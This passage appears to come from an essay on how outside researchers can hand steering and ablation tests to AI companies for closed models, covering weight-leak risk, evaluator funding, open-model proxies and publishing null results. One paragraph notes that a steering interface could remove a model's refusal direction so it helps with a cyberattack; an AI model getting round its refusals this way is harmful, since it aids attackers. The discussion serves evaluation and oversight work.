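The 25 conditions are the unmodified run, the ablation, 20 random directions, two steering runs (one each way), and a run without the user's guess. A company that released only these results could easily notice an attempt to copy the weights.

Risk depends on more than size. Charnock and colleagues cite research showing that outsiders can work out a model's width from the probabilities it gives to tokens, and that activations and gradients can help them reconstruct other parts. Steering creates a separate risk, because a user could have the interface remove the model's refusal direction, and the model might then help with a cyberattack. Running only reviewed code would prevent this better than accepting arbitrary vectors.

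Trade secrets are a separate concern, because a competitor can benefit from much less information than the full weights. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic and OpenAI worried about embedded evaluators taking proprietary knowledge to rivals. The measures under discussion included having employees observe the evaluators and barring anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. Both companies had also sought considerable control over what evaluators published, although Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all of its discussions.

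A researcher can often report results from a proprietary model without revealing much about it. For example, she can say that a direction works "between a half and two-thirds of the way through the model" instead of naming the layer. But if an effect depends on an unusual component that the company keeps secret, a full explanation has to describe that component. The company may then have a legitimate reason to redact the detail that others need to judge the claim.

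The third objection is *staff time*, and for a test like this one it may be the most important. The computing cost is small. Her search for a layer and strength takes 20,800 answers, and the final test takes 25,000. At 200 tokens per answer, including the question, the target has to process about 9.2 million tokens. Using the standard estimate of two operations per parameter for each token, the total is

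2 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (9.2 × 10⁶) ≈ 1.3 × 10¹⁸ operations.

A modern GPU running at a tenth of its peak speed could do this in about four hours, although the model is too large to fit on a single GPU. An engineer would need far longer to review the code, connect it to the company's systems and check what may leave the company. The engineers with the right experience are probably also the ones the company most wants working on its next model.

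Charnock and colleagues suggest appointing one person to deal with evaluators and using standard terms, so that each project does not begin with a new negotiation. One commenter on *Model access for third-parties* also expects access to become easier to provide, because companies will want to rely less on trusting their own employees. They will therefore need secure interfaces for internal use, and can then offer some of them to outsiders. This is plausible, but too uncertain to plan a project around.

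Running this test could also lead dozens of other researchers to request their own. To limit the work, the company could hold an open call twice a year and accept only the few packages that other researchers had already reproduced in open models. However, the company would still be choosing which claims about its model to test.

### Who pays the evaluators

Even an evaluator with full access may depend on the company for money. Anthropic's first named embedded evaluator was Faculty, the AI business of the consultancy Accenture. According to the Tom's Guide article *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic will fund Accenture's work directly and already runs a joint business group with it. In an open letter, a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators should not have other significant business with the companies they assess.

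Nonprofits can avoid depending on AI companies for money if they have other funding. METR raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, and Anthropic has discussed pilots in which nonprofits would cover their own costs. But nonprofits still depend on the company for access, and an evaluator who publishes something embarrassing may not be invited back. Brundage and colleagues want rules that stop companies from choosing auditors they expect to be favourable, and waiting periods for people who move between auditing and the industry.

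These conflicts are probably mild for a claim about agreement. They would matter much more if the company planned to use the result to justify dropping a safeguard, because it would then have a financial interest in passing.

### Can large open models take the place of closed ones?

Outside researchers can already study some very large models. Concept injection has been tested in Llama 3.1 405B, and steering in a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters. Both models are well above the 70 billion parameters of the running example. Anyone with enough hardware can repeat these experiments without a company's permission. For claims about large chat models in general, such repeatable tests may be better than a single test in a closed model.

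Open models can also raise confidence in a claim about a closed one. Suppose nobody knows how often a finding like this holds, so that every success rate from 0 to 1 seems equally likely. If it then holds in all n model families tested, the chance that it holds in the next is

(n + 1) / (n + 2).

After five successes in five model families, the estimated probability of another success is 6/7, or 86%, which is above the 75% the company needed before removing the direction from its deployed model. Dropping a safeguard requires odds better than 20 to 1. That would take 20 families without a failure, and it would be hard to find 20 that were both large and independently trained.

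The formula also assumes that the closed model resembles a random draw from the same population, which is the weakest part of the argument. Open models are often trained on similar data, and sometimes on each other's outputs, so results from five families may provide less evidence than five independent tests would. A closed model may also have had training that none of the open models had, and differences in training seem to have affected the results on concept injection.

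An open model also cannot stand in for one that is much more capable. *Model access for third-parties* states that, in late June 2026, the public could not use the most powerful internal models at any price. If a behaviour first appears in one of those models, outsiders have no open model where they can look for it. When outsiders test the claim that a particular closed model agrees with its users because of a particular direction, a large open model is still only a proxy, though a better one than a small model.

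Outside researchers should test their claims on open models before asking a company for access to its closed ones. That way they can eliminate weak claims and faulty code without using the company's time. If a claim fails in three large open models, the researcher probably shouldn't request access.

### What a good handover contains

A company is more likely to run an outside researcher's test if its engineers don't have to design any of it. The researcher's test plan already contains most of what they need, but a plan written for her own use can leave out details that someone else would need.

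| Item | What she hands over |
|---|---|
| Claim | One sentence that names the model release, the behaviour, the intervention and the kind of question |
| Code | A script that runs the whole test on an open model, with the results it should give there |
| Data | 1,000 questions for finding the direction, 1,000 for the test, and the grading rules |
| Controls | Random directions, the easy "user offered a guess" direction, a known positive, and accuracy on ordinary questions |
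| Predicted effect | Ablation removes about 50% of suggested errors |
| Failure criterion | The conditions that count against the claim, and those that give no verdict |
| Outputs | Counts for each condition, without activations or layer numbers |
| Publication | A date by which the result becomes public, whatever it is |

An outside researcher should keep all the model-specific code, which reads and changes the residual stream, in one small file, so that company engineers have to rewrite only that file. Before running the script on the closed model, the engineers can run it on the open one and compare their results with hers. If the numbers don't match, the problem is in the installation, and it is much easier to find on the open model than on the closed one.

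If a researcher publishes the test questions in advance, they may end up in the target model's training data, and the model could learn the right answers. If she keeps them secret until after the test, readers may suspect that she chose them to suit the result. She can instead publish a *hash* of the question file before the test, a short code that would change if anyone altered a single character, and release the questions afterward.

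The engineers should run the known positive first to check that the grader works on the target's answers. They should also record any departures from the plan, such as a different numerical precision or a hidden system prompt that they could not switch off.

### An agreement to publish failures

The promise to publish a null result is the term most likely to cause an argument, because the researcher would rather report a success and the company gains little from publicizing that an outsider's idea did not work. Confidentiality clauses also make it easy to leave a null result unpublished. The Indian Express describes a contract under which an evaluator could not publish confidential information without the company's consent.

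Selective publication would then inflate the apparent success rate, as in the earlier example where readers saw 40 of the 50 successes but only 10 of the 50 failures.

Registering each handover publicly would correct much of this, even without further disclosure. In that example, readers would know that 100 tests had taken place and that 50 had gone unreported. Four in five of the unreported tests are failures, so a missing result would be evidence of failure. The registration needs only a title, a date and the hash of the package.

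The agreement should also specify what the company may remove. Anthropic's terms with METR are a reasonable template, since they define the categories of redaction in advance and let the evaluator object publicly. For a small test, the parties could agree to always publish at least the result (pass, fail or no verdict), the interval for the effect, and which controls worked, since none of these reveals how the company built the model.

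A deadline matters because a company can delay without formally refusing. Ninety days would leave time for a security review and factual corrections. After that, the researcher could publish the agreed minimum without further approval.

If the company turns her down, she should still publish the package, with the test questions sealed. An embedded evaluator with the right access, or the company itself, could run it later to investigate why the model agrees with people who are wrong.
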